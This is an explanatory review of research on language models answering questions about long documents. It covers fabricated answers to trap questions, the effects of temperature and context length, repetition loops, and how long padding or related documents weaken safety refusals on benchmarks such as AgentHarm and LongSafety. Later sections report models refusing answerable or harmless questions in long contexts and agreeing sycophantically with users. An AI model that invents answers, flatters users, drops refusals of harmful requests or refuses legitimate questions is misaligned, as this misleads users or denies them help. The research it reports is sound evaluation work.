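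The trap questions are the best feature of the design, because they leave no doubt about whether the model invented its answer. The main weakness is that all the results come from the company's own framework, and nobody has repeated them with another. The documents are in English and follow templates, so they lack the ambiguities and contradictions of real files. Generative AI drafted most of the March preprint and built its tables, although the researchers say they reviewed everything.

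### Longer inputs

Between 32K and 128K, the 26 models lost a median of 10.4 percentage points of overall accuracy. The losses ranged from 3.2 points for GLM 4.7 to 28.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. Only Llama 3.2 1B improved, by 3.8 points, but it answered so few questions correctly at either length that the gain means little. The 11 models that also ran at 200K lost an average of 23.9 points between 32K and 200K.

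The table shows results for six models, in per cent. Each figure is the best result across the temperatures and hardware tested, so a model's accuracy and fabrication figures may come from different settings.

| Model | Accuracy, 32K | Accuracy, 128K | Accuracy, 200K | Fabrication, 32K | Fabrication, 128K | Fabrication, 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.40 | 87.43 | – | 1.19 | 3.19 | – |
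| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.87 | 87.85 | 82.68 | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.26 | 85.81 | 37.65 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.42 | 83.20 | 57.11 | 16.27 | 10.42 | 46.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.76 | 42.08 | – | 49.50 | 56.67 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.11 | 44.15 | – | 39.98 | 32.15 | – |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate of any model at 32K (1.19%) and at 128K (3.19%). It did not run at 200K, where Qwen3 Next had the lowest rate, 10.25%. The ninefold increase in the lowest rate between 32K and 200K therefore compares two different models. Qwen3 Next's own rate rose only from 7.04% to 10.25%. The published percentages at 32K are consistent with a set of 126 trap questions asked eight times each. If so, GLM 4.5's 1.19% is 12 invented answers in 1,008 replies. The temperature was chosen after the results were known, so a user who has to pick one in advance should expect somewhat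 higher rates.

GLM 4.6 was one of the better models at 128K, but at 200K it invented an answer to about 70% of the trap questions. In an earlier version of the test, which used other documents and only T = 0.4, Roig found a similar rise, from 10.2% at 32K to 78.6% at 200K. A user who tested GLM 4.6 only at 32K, or even at 128K, would not have seen this problem.

Between 32K and 128K, the best-case fabrication rate rose in 19 of the 26 models and fell in seven. The falls were largest in three weak models: Llama 3.2 1B (19 points), Granite 4.0 H Small (9) and Llama 3.1 8B (8). Perhaps a model that can no longer find much in the text replies "unknown" more often, which is the correct reply to a trap question. But the rate also fell by 6 points in GLM 4.7, which is not a weak model, before rising sharply at 200K. The other three falls were small, and one was in an 8-bit copy of Qwen3 235B.

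The rates for single models are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. In the earlier version, Llama 3.1 8B's fabrication rate rose from 62.5% at 32K to 71.3% at 128K instead of falling, and Qwen3 Next's rate at 32K was 40.9%, compared with 7.04% in March. The earlier version had only about 11 trap questions at 32K, so a few awkward ones could move the result by tens of points, even if the model answered each one many times.

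In both versions, a longer input also made some questions harder. Counting a landlord's leases takes more work with 60 leases to check than with 10. For Qwen3 Coder 480B, accuracy on questions that combine documents fell from 93.07% at 32K to 60.70% at 200K, while grounding fell from 92.86% to 81.71%. Part of the loss in overall accuracy therefore comes from harder questions rather than from length itself. The grounding questions also get harder, because a longer collection contains more leases that resemble the right one.

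### Length without a harder question

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length by keeping the question the same and adding only text that does not answer it. Chroma makes a search database for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that short, well-chosen inputs work better. The company tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and members of the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families, at T = 0 wherever the model allowed it.

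Most of the experiments are variations on the "needle in a haystack" test, in which experimenters hide one sentence, the needle, in a long text and ask a question that only the needle answers. In the original version, the question and the needle share words, and most models find the needle almost every time. Chroma wrote eight needles for each question, some less similar to it in meaning than others. In short inputs, the better models answered correctly even with the less similar needles. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster with these needles than with the more similar ones. The question and the needle stayed the same, so the added text must have caused the loss.

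The content of the added text also affected accuracy. One question was about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. Chroma inserted up to four distractors, sentences that nearly answer the question, such as one giving a professor's advice. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. This resembles Roig's test, where every lease is a distractor for questions about the others.

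Models also found the needle more easily when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. Dilution of attention alone doesn't easily explain this, because the shuffled text has just as many tokens. Chroma doesn't propose a mechanism for this result or for the general decline with length.

A more realistic experiment asked models 306 questions about long chat histories, giving them either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Reasoning modes raised accuracy in both conditions but did not eliminate the difference. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of short inputs, because people had already selected the relevant passages, and an automatic search tool would sometimes select the wrong ones.

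Position within the input seems to matter less than it used to. In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that models had trouble using information from the middle of long inputs, which led to the common advice to put important facts at the beginning or the end. Chroma placed its needles at 11 positions and found no notable differences. In another of its tests, models had to copy out a text that repeated one word up to 10,000 times, with a single different word among the repeats. Position did matter here, as models were most likely to put the different word in the right place when it came near the beginning. But the output in this test was as long as the input, so the result may not apply to short answers about a document.

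Performance on other recent benchmarks also falls with context length when the task involves more than matching words. In NoLiMa (2025), a question might ask which character has been to Helsinki, when the text says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Nearly three quarters of the questions need such outside knowledge, so the benchmark tests memory as well as reading. In AbsenceBench (2025), models have to recognise that a passage is missing from a text, which is closer to what a trap question requires. Scores on it also fall with length.

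All of these models are at least a year old. Signal65's *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (2026) applies Roig's method to newer ones, including Kimi K2.5, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B in its reasoning mode did best overall and was one of a handful of models that stayed accurate at every length. Only three of the 54 models kept what Signal65 calls production-grade accuracy at 200K. The study was commissioned and uses the same test, and Signal65 supplied the computing power for Roig's March study, so it is not independent confirmation. Still, it suggests that the decline with length was common in mid-2026 and that a few models largely avoid it.

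### Finding facts and inventing them

At 32K, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were almost equally good at finding facts, with best grounding scores of 91.47% and 90.18%. But GLM 4.5 Air invented an answer to 3.37% of the trap questions, and Llama 3.1 70B to 49.50%. A test with only answerable questions would not have shown this difference.

Such a difference can arise because an answer depends both on how well the model matches the question to the text and on how close a match has to be before the model answers. Suppose someone asks for the rent paid by Marisa Tan, who has no lease, and the documents contain a lease for Maria Tan. A model that always gives the closest match will state Maria's rent. When the person in the question does have a lease, the closest match is usually correct, so the model's grounding score stays high.

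*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* concludes that grounding and resistance to fabrication are distinct and only weakly correlated. Its data support the distinction better than the weak correlation. Across the 35 models in its main 32K table, grounding and fabrication correlate at about −0.69, so models that find more facts tend to invent fewer. Llama 3.1 70B is an unusually clear exception. The distinction still matters in practice because a correlation of that size allows models with the same grounding score to fabricate at very different rates.

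Roig also suggests that resistance to fabrication comes from specific training, not size. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the model with 405 billion weights fabricated 26.51% of the time, the one with 70 billion 49.50% and the one with 8 billion 39.98%, so size is a poor guide to how often a model fabricates. But because Roig did not vary the models' training, the explanation remains a guess.

Chroma's results show that an overly cautious model can miss answers that are in the text. When the text contained distractors, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 often replied that they could find no answer, while the GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong one. The same caution lowered the Claude models' scores on long chat histories. Asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give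 the dates, although it did. A longer input can thus lead a cautious model to miss facts and a model that nearly always answers to invent them.

### Which temperature is best?

Roig compared the four temperatures in 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware, and counted how often each setting came first:

| Measure | T = 0 best | One of the three higher settings best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 | 36 |
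| Combining documents | 51 | 39 |
| Grounding | 42 | 48 |
| Fabrication (lowest rate) | 42 | 48 |

From the last row, the preprint concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for the majority of models. That does not follow, because T = 0 is only one of the four settings compared, and the other three are all higher. If temperature had no effect and each setting were equally likely to come first, T = 0 would come first in about a quarter of the 90 combinations, or 22 or 23. It came first in 42, so by this measure it did better than expected on fabrication.

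A quarter is only a rough baseline, though, because the score at T = 0 is less reliable than the others. Averaging eight runs at T = 1 smooths out some of the random variation between them, but eight greedy runs are nearly identical, so their average is hardly more reliable than a single run. A noisier score is more often the highest or the lowest, so T = 0 would come first, and also last, more than a quarter of the time even if temperature had no real effect. If the greedy runs were exact copies and a single run were equally noisy at every temperature, T = 0 would come first about 39% of the time, or in 35 of 90 combinations. The 42 wins on fabrication are not far above 35, but the 54 wins on accuracy are, which suggests that greedy decoding has a small real advantage in accuracy. Even this comparison is approximate, because many of the 90 combinations involve the same model at another length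 or on other hardware.

A count of wins also doesn't show how large they were. At 32K, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 points, and at 200K most gaps were smaller. Chance differences can be just as large. Two servers with the same type of graphics processor ran Qwen3 235B at T = 0 and produced fabrication rates of 24.01% and 21.63%. Many of the wins in the table may therefore be due to chance.

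The gap between temperatures was larger for some models. At 32K, changing the temperature shifted overall accuracy by 8.8 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.9 for Llama 3.1 405B. On questions that draw on more than one document, the largest gap was 11.9 points, for GLM 4.6 at 128K. Anyone who relies on one model for such questions has reason to test it at several temperatures.

The software can matter more than the temperature. With a 32K context on AMD processors, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 14.38% of the time at T = 0, 0.4 and 0.7 alike. On Nvidia processors, its rate ranged from 6.35% to 8.43%. The other models behaved much the same on both kinds of hardware, so Roig suspects the difference came from the inference framework, vLLM, which was about two months older on the AMD servers.

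Two smaller studies tested temperature on other tasks with supplied text. Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, gave four older models of about seven billion weights medical questions together with the relevant passages. Their software broke each reply into simple statements and scored, from 0 to 1, how closely these matched a reference answer and the supplied passage. Between T = 0 and T = 1, most scores moved by only 0.01 or 0.02. The exception was Falcon-7B, whose match with the reference answer fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one of the two question sets, and with the passage from 0.65 to 0.52. These scores measure similarity and do not count invented facts, but they fit the pattern in answers from memory, where random sampling harms some models' answers much more than others'.

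In *Grounded Optimization* (Indukuri and Agrawal, 2026), the task was to rewrite 25 synthetic résumés to suit job advertisements. A program looked for changes that the original did not support, such as a technology that did not yet exist when the person held the job, or a cloud provider the original never mentioned. The table shows GPT-4.1-nano's average number of errors per résumé with and without a set of safeguards.

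| | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 2.48 | 2.12 | 1.72 | 1.80 |
| With safeguards | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

As the temperature rose, errors became slightly less common without safeguards and more common with them. Neither trend is reliable. The rise with safeguards was from three errors to six across all 25 résumés, and the counts without safeguards varied so much between résumés that their standard deviation exceeded their mean at every temperature. Still, a real fall in errors without safeguards would not be surprising. Most of these errors were names of cloud providers, and several of the advertisements asked for experience with particular providers. If the most probable rewrite includes a name from the advertisement, random sampling will sometimes produce a rewrite without it.

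### Endless repetition

The clearest effect of temperature in Roig's data is on replies that never finish. These were rare in most models at 32K but became common in some at 128K and 200K, especially under greedy decoding. The table shows the percentage of replies affected in five of the ten cases the study lists.

| Model and input length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
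| Llama 3.1 8B, 128K | 14.05 | 10.64 | 6.34 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3 4B, 200K | 13.29 | 12.41 | 11.10 | 8.44 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200K | 4.80 | 4.21 | 3.00 | 1.82 |
| GLM 4.6, 200K | 4.64 | 3.79 | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| GLM 4.7, 200K | 2.59 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

In eight of the ten cases, the rate fell at every step from T = 0 to T = 1. In the other two, it stayed below 2% and fluctuated at intermediate temperatures. This consistent pattern is much stronger evidence than the mixed results for accuracy and fabrication.

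Roig detected these failures by counting every reply that reached the maximum length. This measure is indirect, because a reasoning model might also reach the limit with a long intermediate text that does not repeat itself. But most of the questions call for a name, a number or a short list, so a non-reasoning model's reply should rarely need to be that long.

The proposed mechanism is that once a phrase has appeared several times, the model may give a high probability to its appearing again, and each repetition strengthens the pattern. Greedy decoding cannot leave the loop while the next token of the phrase remains the most probable. Suppose that at T = 1 that token has a probability of 90% and a single alternative has the other 10%. The model then has a 35% chance of repeating ten more tokens of the phrase. At T = 0.4, the token's probability rises to 99.6%, and the chance of repeating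 ten more rises to 96%. This would explain why a slightly higher temperature helps only a little. The preprint suggests that long inputs offer more opportunities for such patterns to form, but it did not test this by examining the models' attention.

Low failure rates can still matter in heavy use. At 128K, GLM 4.7 left 0.29% of its replies unfinished at T = 0 and none at T = 1. Roig calculates that, at the T = 0 rate, a service with 1,000 users who each ask ten questions a day would get about 640 unfinished replies a month.

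Roig recommends a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise between accuracy and the risk of loops. In the table, however, 0.4 removed only about a quarter of the failures of Llama 3.1 8B and less than a tenth of those of Qwen3 4B. For a model that is prone to loops, 0.7 or 1 works better, though it typically lowers accuracy by a point or two. Software can also apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, but Roig did not test one. A penalty could cause errors here, because a correct answer often has to repeat a name or a number from the document. Where the task allows it, shortening the input is better, since this reduces loops and usually improves accuracy as well.

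## Do temperature and context length change what a model refuses?

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 makes refusals less repeatable but has no consistent effect on how many harmful requests a model refuses. At a temperature of 2, the models tested so far refuse somewhat fewer. A longer context can have a much larger effect, but whether it increases or decreases refusals depends on the model and on what the added text contains.

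### Twenty replies to each request

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often a model changes its response to the same harmful request. Larsen gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B 876 requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every request at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random generator) at each temperature, giving 20 replies per request from each model and 70,080 in all. Larsen switched off the top-p and top-k cut-offs on sampling. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as refusing, partly complying (giving limited information with warnings) or complying.

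Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of replies that carry the most common label. If n_c of the N replies to a request have label c, then

SSI = max_c(n_c) / N

A request that draws 10 refusals, 7 partial replies and 3 compliant ones has an index of 0.5. The index measures consistency, not safety, so a request the model complies with all 20 times scores the maximum of 1. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8.

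Across all 20 replies, the label changed at least once for 18.4% of requests in Gemma 3 12B and for 26% to 28% in the other three models. The next table shows the percentage of requests whose label changed among just the five replies at the same temperature.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 9.9 |
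| 0.7 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 12.6 |

These percentages are higher than they would be if each request were run only twice, because five replies give the label more chances to change. If each reply to a request independently has a 5% chance of an unusual label, the labels of two replies differ about 10% of the time, but five replies include at least two different labels about 23% of the time.

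One cause of the flips at T = 0, where greedy decoding involves no random draw, is rounding error. A graphics processor that handles many requests at once can add the same numbers in a different order from run to run, and the tiny differences in rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73.4% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

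The other cause is the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1 and sometimes gave different labels to identical texts. This happened for 1 of the 643 requests with five identical Llama replies and 9 of the 154 with five identical Qwen 2.5 replies. If the judge were as inconsistent on all 876 requests as it was on those 154, it would account for about 51 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at T = 0. The rise in flips with temperature is therefore better established than the number of flips at T = 0.

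### How far to trust a single reply

Most safety tests draw one reply per request. To test how reliable this is, Larsen compared single replies from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority label of all five replies at the same temperature, using Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. A single reply matched the majority 98.7% of the time at T = 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. At T = 1, the majority label of three replies matched that of all five 94.8% of the time.

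The single-reply figures measure the same thing as the stability index. If four of five replies to a request are refusals, a reply picked at random matches the majority 80% of the time, and the index is 0.8. The single-reply figures are also somewhat too high, because the single reply is one of the five that determine the majority. A request that the model refuses exactly half the time would still show 69% agreement on average.

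The 98.7% figure applies only to other greedy (T = 0) replies. Testing a model once at T = 0 reliably shows how it responds at that temperature, but users who run it at T = 1 may get a different response.

### Borderline requests

The flips are concentrated in certain kinds of request. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that those for copyrighted text were the least stable, with a mean index of 0.57 across 112 requests. The mean was 0.82 for misinformation, 0.86 for hacking and 0.99 for self-harm, although there were only 15 self-harm requests. Requests containing an alarming word such as "bomb" were slightly more stable than others.

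The ranking is plausible, because reciting a song lyric is less clearly harmful than helping someone hurt themselves, and the margin between refusing and complying is probably smaller. The exact figures are less certain. Larsen classes 89.3% of the copyright requests, 22% of the hacking requests and 20% of the misinformation requests as unstable, which comes to about 132 requests. But the highest total reported for any one model is 14.3% of 876 requests, or about 125. The keyword categories may overlap, or the figures may come from different sets of labels.

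Many of the flips are also mild. On average across the four models, 24.9% of requests changed label at least once in the 20 replies. The share falls to 11.4% if partial replies count as refusals, so fewer than half of the unstable requests switched between full compliance and a partial reply or refusal.

### More flips without more compliance

The models complied least often at T = 1, with 3.0% of requests. Larsen's other totals imply an average of about 6% across all four temperatures, and so about 7% across the three lower ones. Compliance therefore fell by more than half at T = 1, while the number of flips rose.

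Larsen suggests that replies generated at high temperature may be too incoherent to help with the request, so the judge does not count them as compliance. The judge had no label for incoherent text and would have had to label it a refusal or a partial reply. For this explanation to hold, more than half of the replies that would otherwise have complied must have become useless at T = 1. Larsen did not check the replies for coherence.

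In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) later checked for incoherent replies, using software that flagged improbable word sequences, heavy repetition or too few dictionary words. For harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 7B refused under greedy decoding, the software flagged or could not classify only 0.1% of replies at T = 1 and 1.2% at T = 2. These figures count against Larsen's explanation but don't refute it, because Howard and colleagues used top-p = 0.8 and top-k = 20, which remove most nonsensical tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, with top-p = 0.9 as its only cut-off, gave incoherent replies 70.5% of the time at T = 1.5 and nearly always at T = 2. Neither experiment measured coherence at T = 1 without a cut-off, the setting that Larsen used.

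Compliance can also fall without any incoherent text if a model's decisions to comply are closer to a tie than its refusals. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 requests by a margin of 6 logits and complies with the other 10 by a margin of 0.5. Under greedy decoding, its compliance rate is 10%. At T = 1, it complies with the 10 close calls only 62% of the time and almost never with the other 90, so the rate falls to 6.4%. Larsen's data have this pattern. In every model, requests with more compliant replies were also less stable, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. If a model could only comply or refuse, this effect could at most halve the compliance rate, but models can also give partial replies, so the rate could fall further. Both explanations may contribute, and a judge with a separate label for incoherent text could show how much each does.

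By the same reasoning, compliance should rise with temperature when the model only narrowly favours refusing. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) may have seen this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B further on harmless questions and answers, which is known to weaken refusals. They then tested the models on 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench at T = 0 and T = 0.7, adding a min-p of 0.1 at the higher temperature. They repeated each training run with five seeds to see how much the results varied by chance.

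On average, the Llama-based models fulfilled more of the harmful requests at T = 0.7 than at T = 0, with both training sets and at every training length. Temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based models. The Llama result is uncertain because the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped considerably, so someone who trained only one model could have found the opposite effect. After four passes through one training set, for example, five Llama models that differed only in their training seed fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests at T = 0.7.

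### Temperatures up to 2

Howard and colleagues at the software company Thoughtworks tested higher temperatures on seven models, most of them newer than those Larsen tested, including Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.8-27B. They used 2,650 prompts, about half harmful and half harmless, and drew ten replies to each at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. Three judges voted on whether each reply was a refusal.

At T = 1, the models still refused 94% to nearly 100% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding (T = 0), depending on the model and the prompt collection. At T = 2, the range was 84% to 98%, averaging 91.9%. Because the comparison covers only prompts that the model refused at T = 0, it can't show whether higher temperatures also cause new refusals. Some of these prompts were harmless, and the model should have answered them.

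Results for all the prompts, including those the model originally answered, give a fairer picture. The table shows results for the largest collection, WildJailbreak, with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. Incoherent replies count as neither refusals nor answers.

| Model | Harmful refused, T = 0 | Harmful refused, T = 2 | Harmless answered, T = 0 | Harmless answered, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
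| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6% | 73.2% | 94.0% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 83.9% | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.3% | 78.7% | 91.9% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 82.2% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 85.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 85.0% | 78.6% | 88.3% | 89.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.9% | 75.7% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 71.9% | 94.2% | 93.0% |

In five of the seven models, the refusal rate for harmful prompts fell by less than three points. The two larger drops probably have different causes. Gemma-4-E4B refused fewer harmful prompts and answered slightly more harmless ones, so it became more compliant in general. Qwen3.8-27B refused fewer harmful prompts but answered fewer harmless ones, which suggests that much of its text became incoherent. Its rate of incoherent replies was the highest in the comparison, at up to 7.2%.

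Refusals of individual prompts were less consistent than these averages suggest. At T = 1, between 3% and 17% of the prompts that a model had refused under greedy decoding got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries. At T = 2, between 15% and 38% did.

Higher temperatures also change how a model words its refusals. On harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had refused under greedy decoding, 72.5% of its replies opened with a standard refusal phrase at T = 1, compared with 47.3% at T = 2. The judges classed about 96% of the replies as refusals at T = 1 and 92% at T = 2. Searching for stock phrases would therefore greatly overstate the effect of temperature on how often the model refuses.

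The judges may understate the effect of temperature. Three of the researchers labelled 50 replies by hand, and the judges agreed with their majority verdict on 45. In the other five cases, the judges classed the reply as a refusal and the majority did not. Replies that the judges classed as refusals despite containing none of the usual wording rose from 6.5% at T = 1 to 18.5% at T = 2, and some of these may not have been refusals.

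### What happens before the first word

Before a model writes anything, its internal state indicates whether it will refuse. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers that one layer computes for the last token of the prompt, to predict whether the greedy reply would be a refusal. The classifier's AUROC was 0.992 to 0.996 on the seven models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing would give 0.5.

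This result does not prove that the model decides whether to refuse at that token. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in subject, so a classifier that only detects a harmful subject would also predict most refusals. But the result helps explain why temperature has a limited effect on clear cases, since the logits already strongly favour one response when the software samples the first token.

Sampling can still produce a reply that doesn't open with the usual refusal. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 of 100 harmful prompts from the JailbreakBench collection and began 87 of these refusals with the same words, "I'm sorry, but I". At T = 2, 57% of its replies to those 91 prompts began with the same four tokens as the greedy reply. Another 19% opened with a different refusal phrase, and the remaining 24% opened with no known refusal phrase.

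Howard and colleagues also tracked features, which are patterns of internal activity that a second network had learned to detect. One feature associated with refusals was active at 48.7% of the first four token positions at T = 1 and 41.4% at T = 2. Features that were about as common but unrelated to refusing hardly changed. The refusal feature was active about half as often in replies that opened with a new refusal phrase as in replies that repeated the greedy opening. Howard and colleagues describe this as a weakening of refusal features, but the feature responds partly to refusal wording, so some of the weakening may reflect the new wording.

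Their remedy, refusal-gated decoding, relies on the predictable way refusals open. Whatever the chosen temperature, the software first decodes greedily and compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. If the text stops matching, usually after one to three tokens, the software discards it and samples a reply from the original prompt at the chosen temperature. If the text keeps matching, the software completes the reply greedily, because sampling the rest could still lead away from the refusal.

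At T = 2, the gate raised the share of greedy refusals that remained refusals from 91.9% to 98.3% on average. It added only 2% to 4% to the typical response time for prompts that the model answers. Most of the remaining losses came from refusals with unusual openings that were not on the list. The gate also preserves mistaken refusals. Gemma-4-E4B answered 76.6% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts under ordinary sampling at T = 2 but only 68.5% with the gate.

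### Harmless padding

A longer context changes the logits themselves and can therefore affect even clear cases. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful requests. They tested agents, which are language models that use tools such as web search to carry out tasks in several steps. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of 44 harmful tasks with harmless counterparts and simulated tools. A program scored how much of each task the agent completed, and a judge decided whether the agent had refused.

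With random tokens after the task, the four models behaved in four different ways:

- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens.
- Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% without padding and far fewer with 200,000 tokens. The paper's abstract puts the final rate at about 10%, but its main text describes a fall by half, to about 40%.
- GPT-5 refused most of the tasks at every length up to 150,000 tokens.
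- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, then more often as the input approached its limit of 128,000.

Long padding also made the agents less capable, so a rise or fall in refusals is weak evidence about safety here. On harmless tasks, GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. An agent that cannot complete any task is not dangerous, even if it refuses less. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of the additional refusals. They accessed the models through online services, whose own filters may have affected the results.

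The type and position of the padding also affected the agents' scores. GPT-4.1-nano completed more of the harmful tasks when the padding was passages from novels or encyclopaedia articles than when it was random tokens, and it completed the fewest when the padding was a list of other tasks to ignore. In both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, scores fell more slowly when the padding came before the task, perhaps because the instructions were then close to the point where the agent began to act. These comparisons concern completed tasks, while the refusal rates above come only from tests with random tokens after the task. The experiment shows that length can change refusals in some models, but it does not predict what happens in a long chat, where meaningful text comes before the latest request.

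A model can also refuse harmless questions more often in long contexts. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested questions with a false premise, where the right response is to point out the mistake. The table shows the percentage of these questions that each of three models declined to answer at all.

| Model | 2K tokens | 16K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.0 | 14.2 | 70.4 | 89.6 | – | – |
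| Gemini Flash | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 36.2 | – | – |

Claude Sonnet 5 reached 78.8% at 512K. All of these models refused more near their longest tested inputs than at 2K, but the increase began at very different lengths. This pattern resembles Chroma's results, in which the Claude models often replied that they could find no answer in a long text. If a test contained only harmful requests, a model that refused more as the context grew would appear to become safer. A test of refusals in long contexts therefore also needs harmless requests of the same length.

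### Documents related to the request

Padding is unrelated to the request, but in practice people often supply a document and ask for something based on it. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built *LongSafety*, a benchmark of 1,543 such cases, with documents averaging 5,424 words. Each case pairs a text on a sensitive subject with a risky instruction, such as a request to summarise ways of obtaining personal data for illegal use. They tested 16 models, mostly from 2024, with greedy decoding. Their evaluation program, which matched human labels in 92% of 500 test cases, classified each reply as safe or unsafe. Safe replies could be either refusals or harmless answers.

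All 16 models did worse with the document than with the instruction alone. The share of safe results fell from 89.9% to 77.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 73.7% to 40.4% for GPT-4o and from 74.2% to 13.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Only the two Claude models stayed above 55%.

Part of the fall comes from the scoring. Lu and colleagues placed the instruction once before the document and once after it, and counted a case as safe only if both replies were safe. If Llama-3.1-8B had stayed at 74.2% in each position and the two results had been independent, its combined score would still have dropped to 55%. Some replies to the bare instruction may also have been safe only because the model had no document to summarise or rewrite. These two effects are unlikely to explain the whole fall to 13.4%.

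Two smaller experiments in the same study help to separate the effect of content from that of length. In the first, Lu and colleagues gave four models 400 of the instructions with no context, random words, an unrelated document or the original document, keeping the three kinds of context equally long. All four models were least safe with the original document, and similarly safe with random words and unrelated documents. The original document made a clear difference for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but the two Llama 3.1 models varied much less between the three kinds of context.

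The second experiment used shorter versions of 200 long documents, built from their most relevant paragraphs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe once given 500 words of relevant text, but more text made little difference. The Llama models continued to become less safe as the text grew, though their decline may not be due to length alone, because each longer version also contained more text on the sensitive subject. Still, in both experiments, a short, relevant passage could cause most of the decline in safety for some models, while length mattered more for others.

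People can also write long prompts specifically to weaken a model's refusals, which is a separate problem from the effect of ordinary documents.

Training can reduce the weakness. A different project with the same name, *LongSafety* (2024), trained open-weight models on examples of safe behaviour in long contexts. Some of these models matched or outperformed commercial ones on the project's own benchmark, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. But half of the benchmark's ten tasks also appear in the training data, and its questions are multiple-choice. A model that picks the safe option from a list may still write an unsafe reply of its own.

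## What makes a model more flattering?

Sycophancy depends more on what the input says about the user than on how long the input is. A one-paragraph description of the user makes most models more agreeable, whereas tens of thousands of tokens of neutral text have smaller effects, which increase sycophancy in some experiments and reduce it in others. We can predict some effects of temperature and quantisation from the decision margin, but these predictions still need to be tested.

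### Agreeing with users and mirroring them

A model can please its user by agreeing with a claim or by mirroring the user's outlook. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) call these agreement sycophancy and perspective sycophancy. A model shows the first when it finds no fault with a user who asks whether they were wrong to mock a friend's cooking. The second is harder to notice. When asked to explain an immigration policy, a model might pick a stricter one for a conservative than for a liberal and describe both accurately. Jain, Park and colleagues accept that the point at which mirroring becomes excessive is partly a value judgement.

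To study both with realistic input, Jain and colleagues asked 38 students at US colleges to use a chatbot for two weeks for any text question they would normally ask a language model. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and kept everything in one conversation, which averaged 34,416 tokens per student. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice. They adapted these from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and ended each with a question such as "Was I wrong?" GPT-4o labelled a reply sycophantic only if it suggested no wrongdoing by the user. Its labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of 300 replies.

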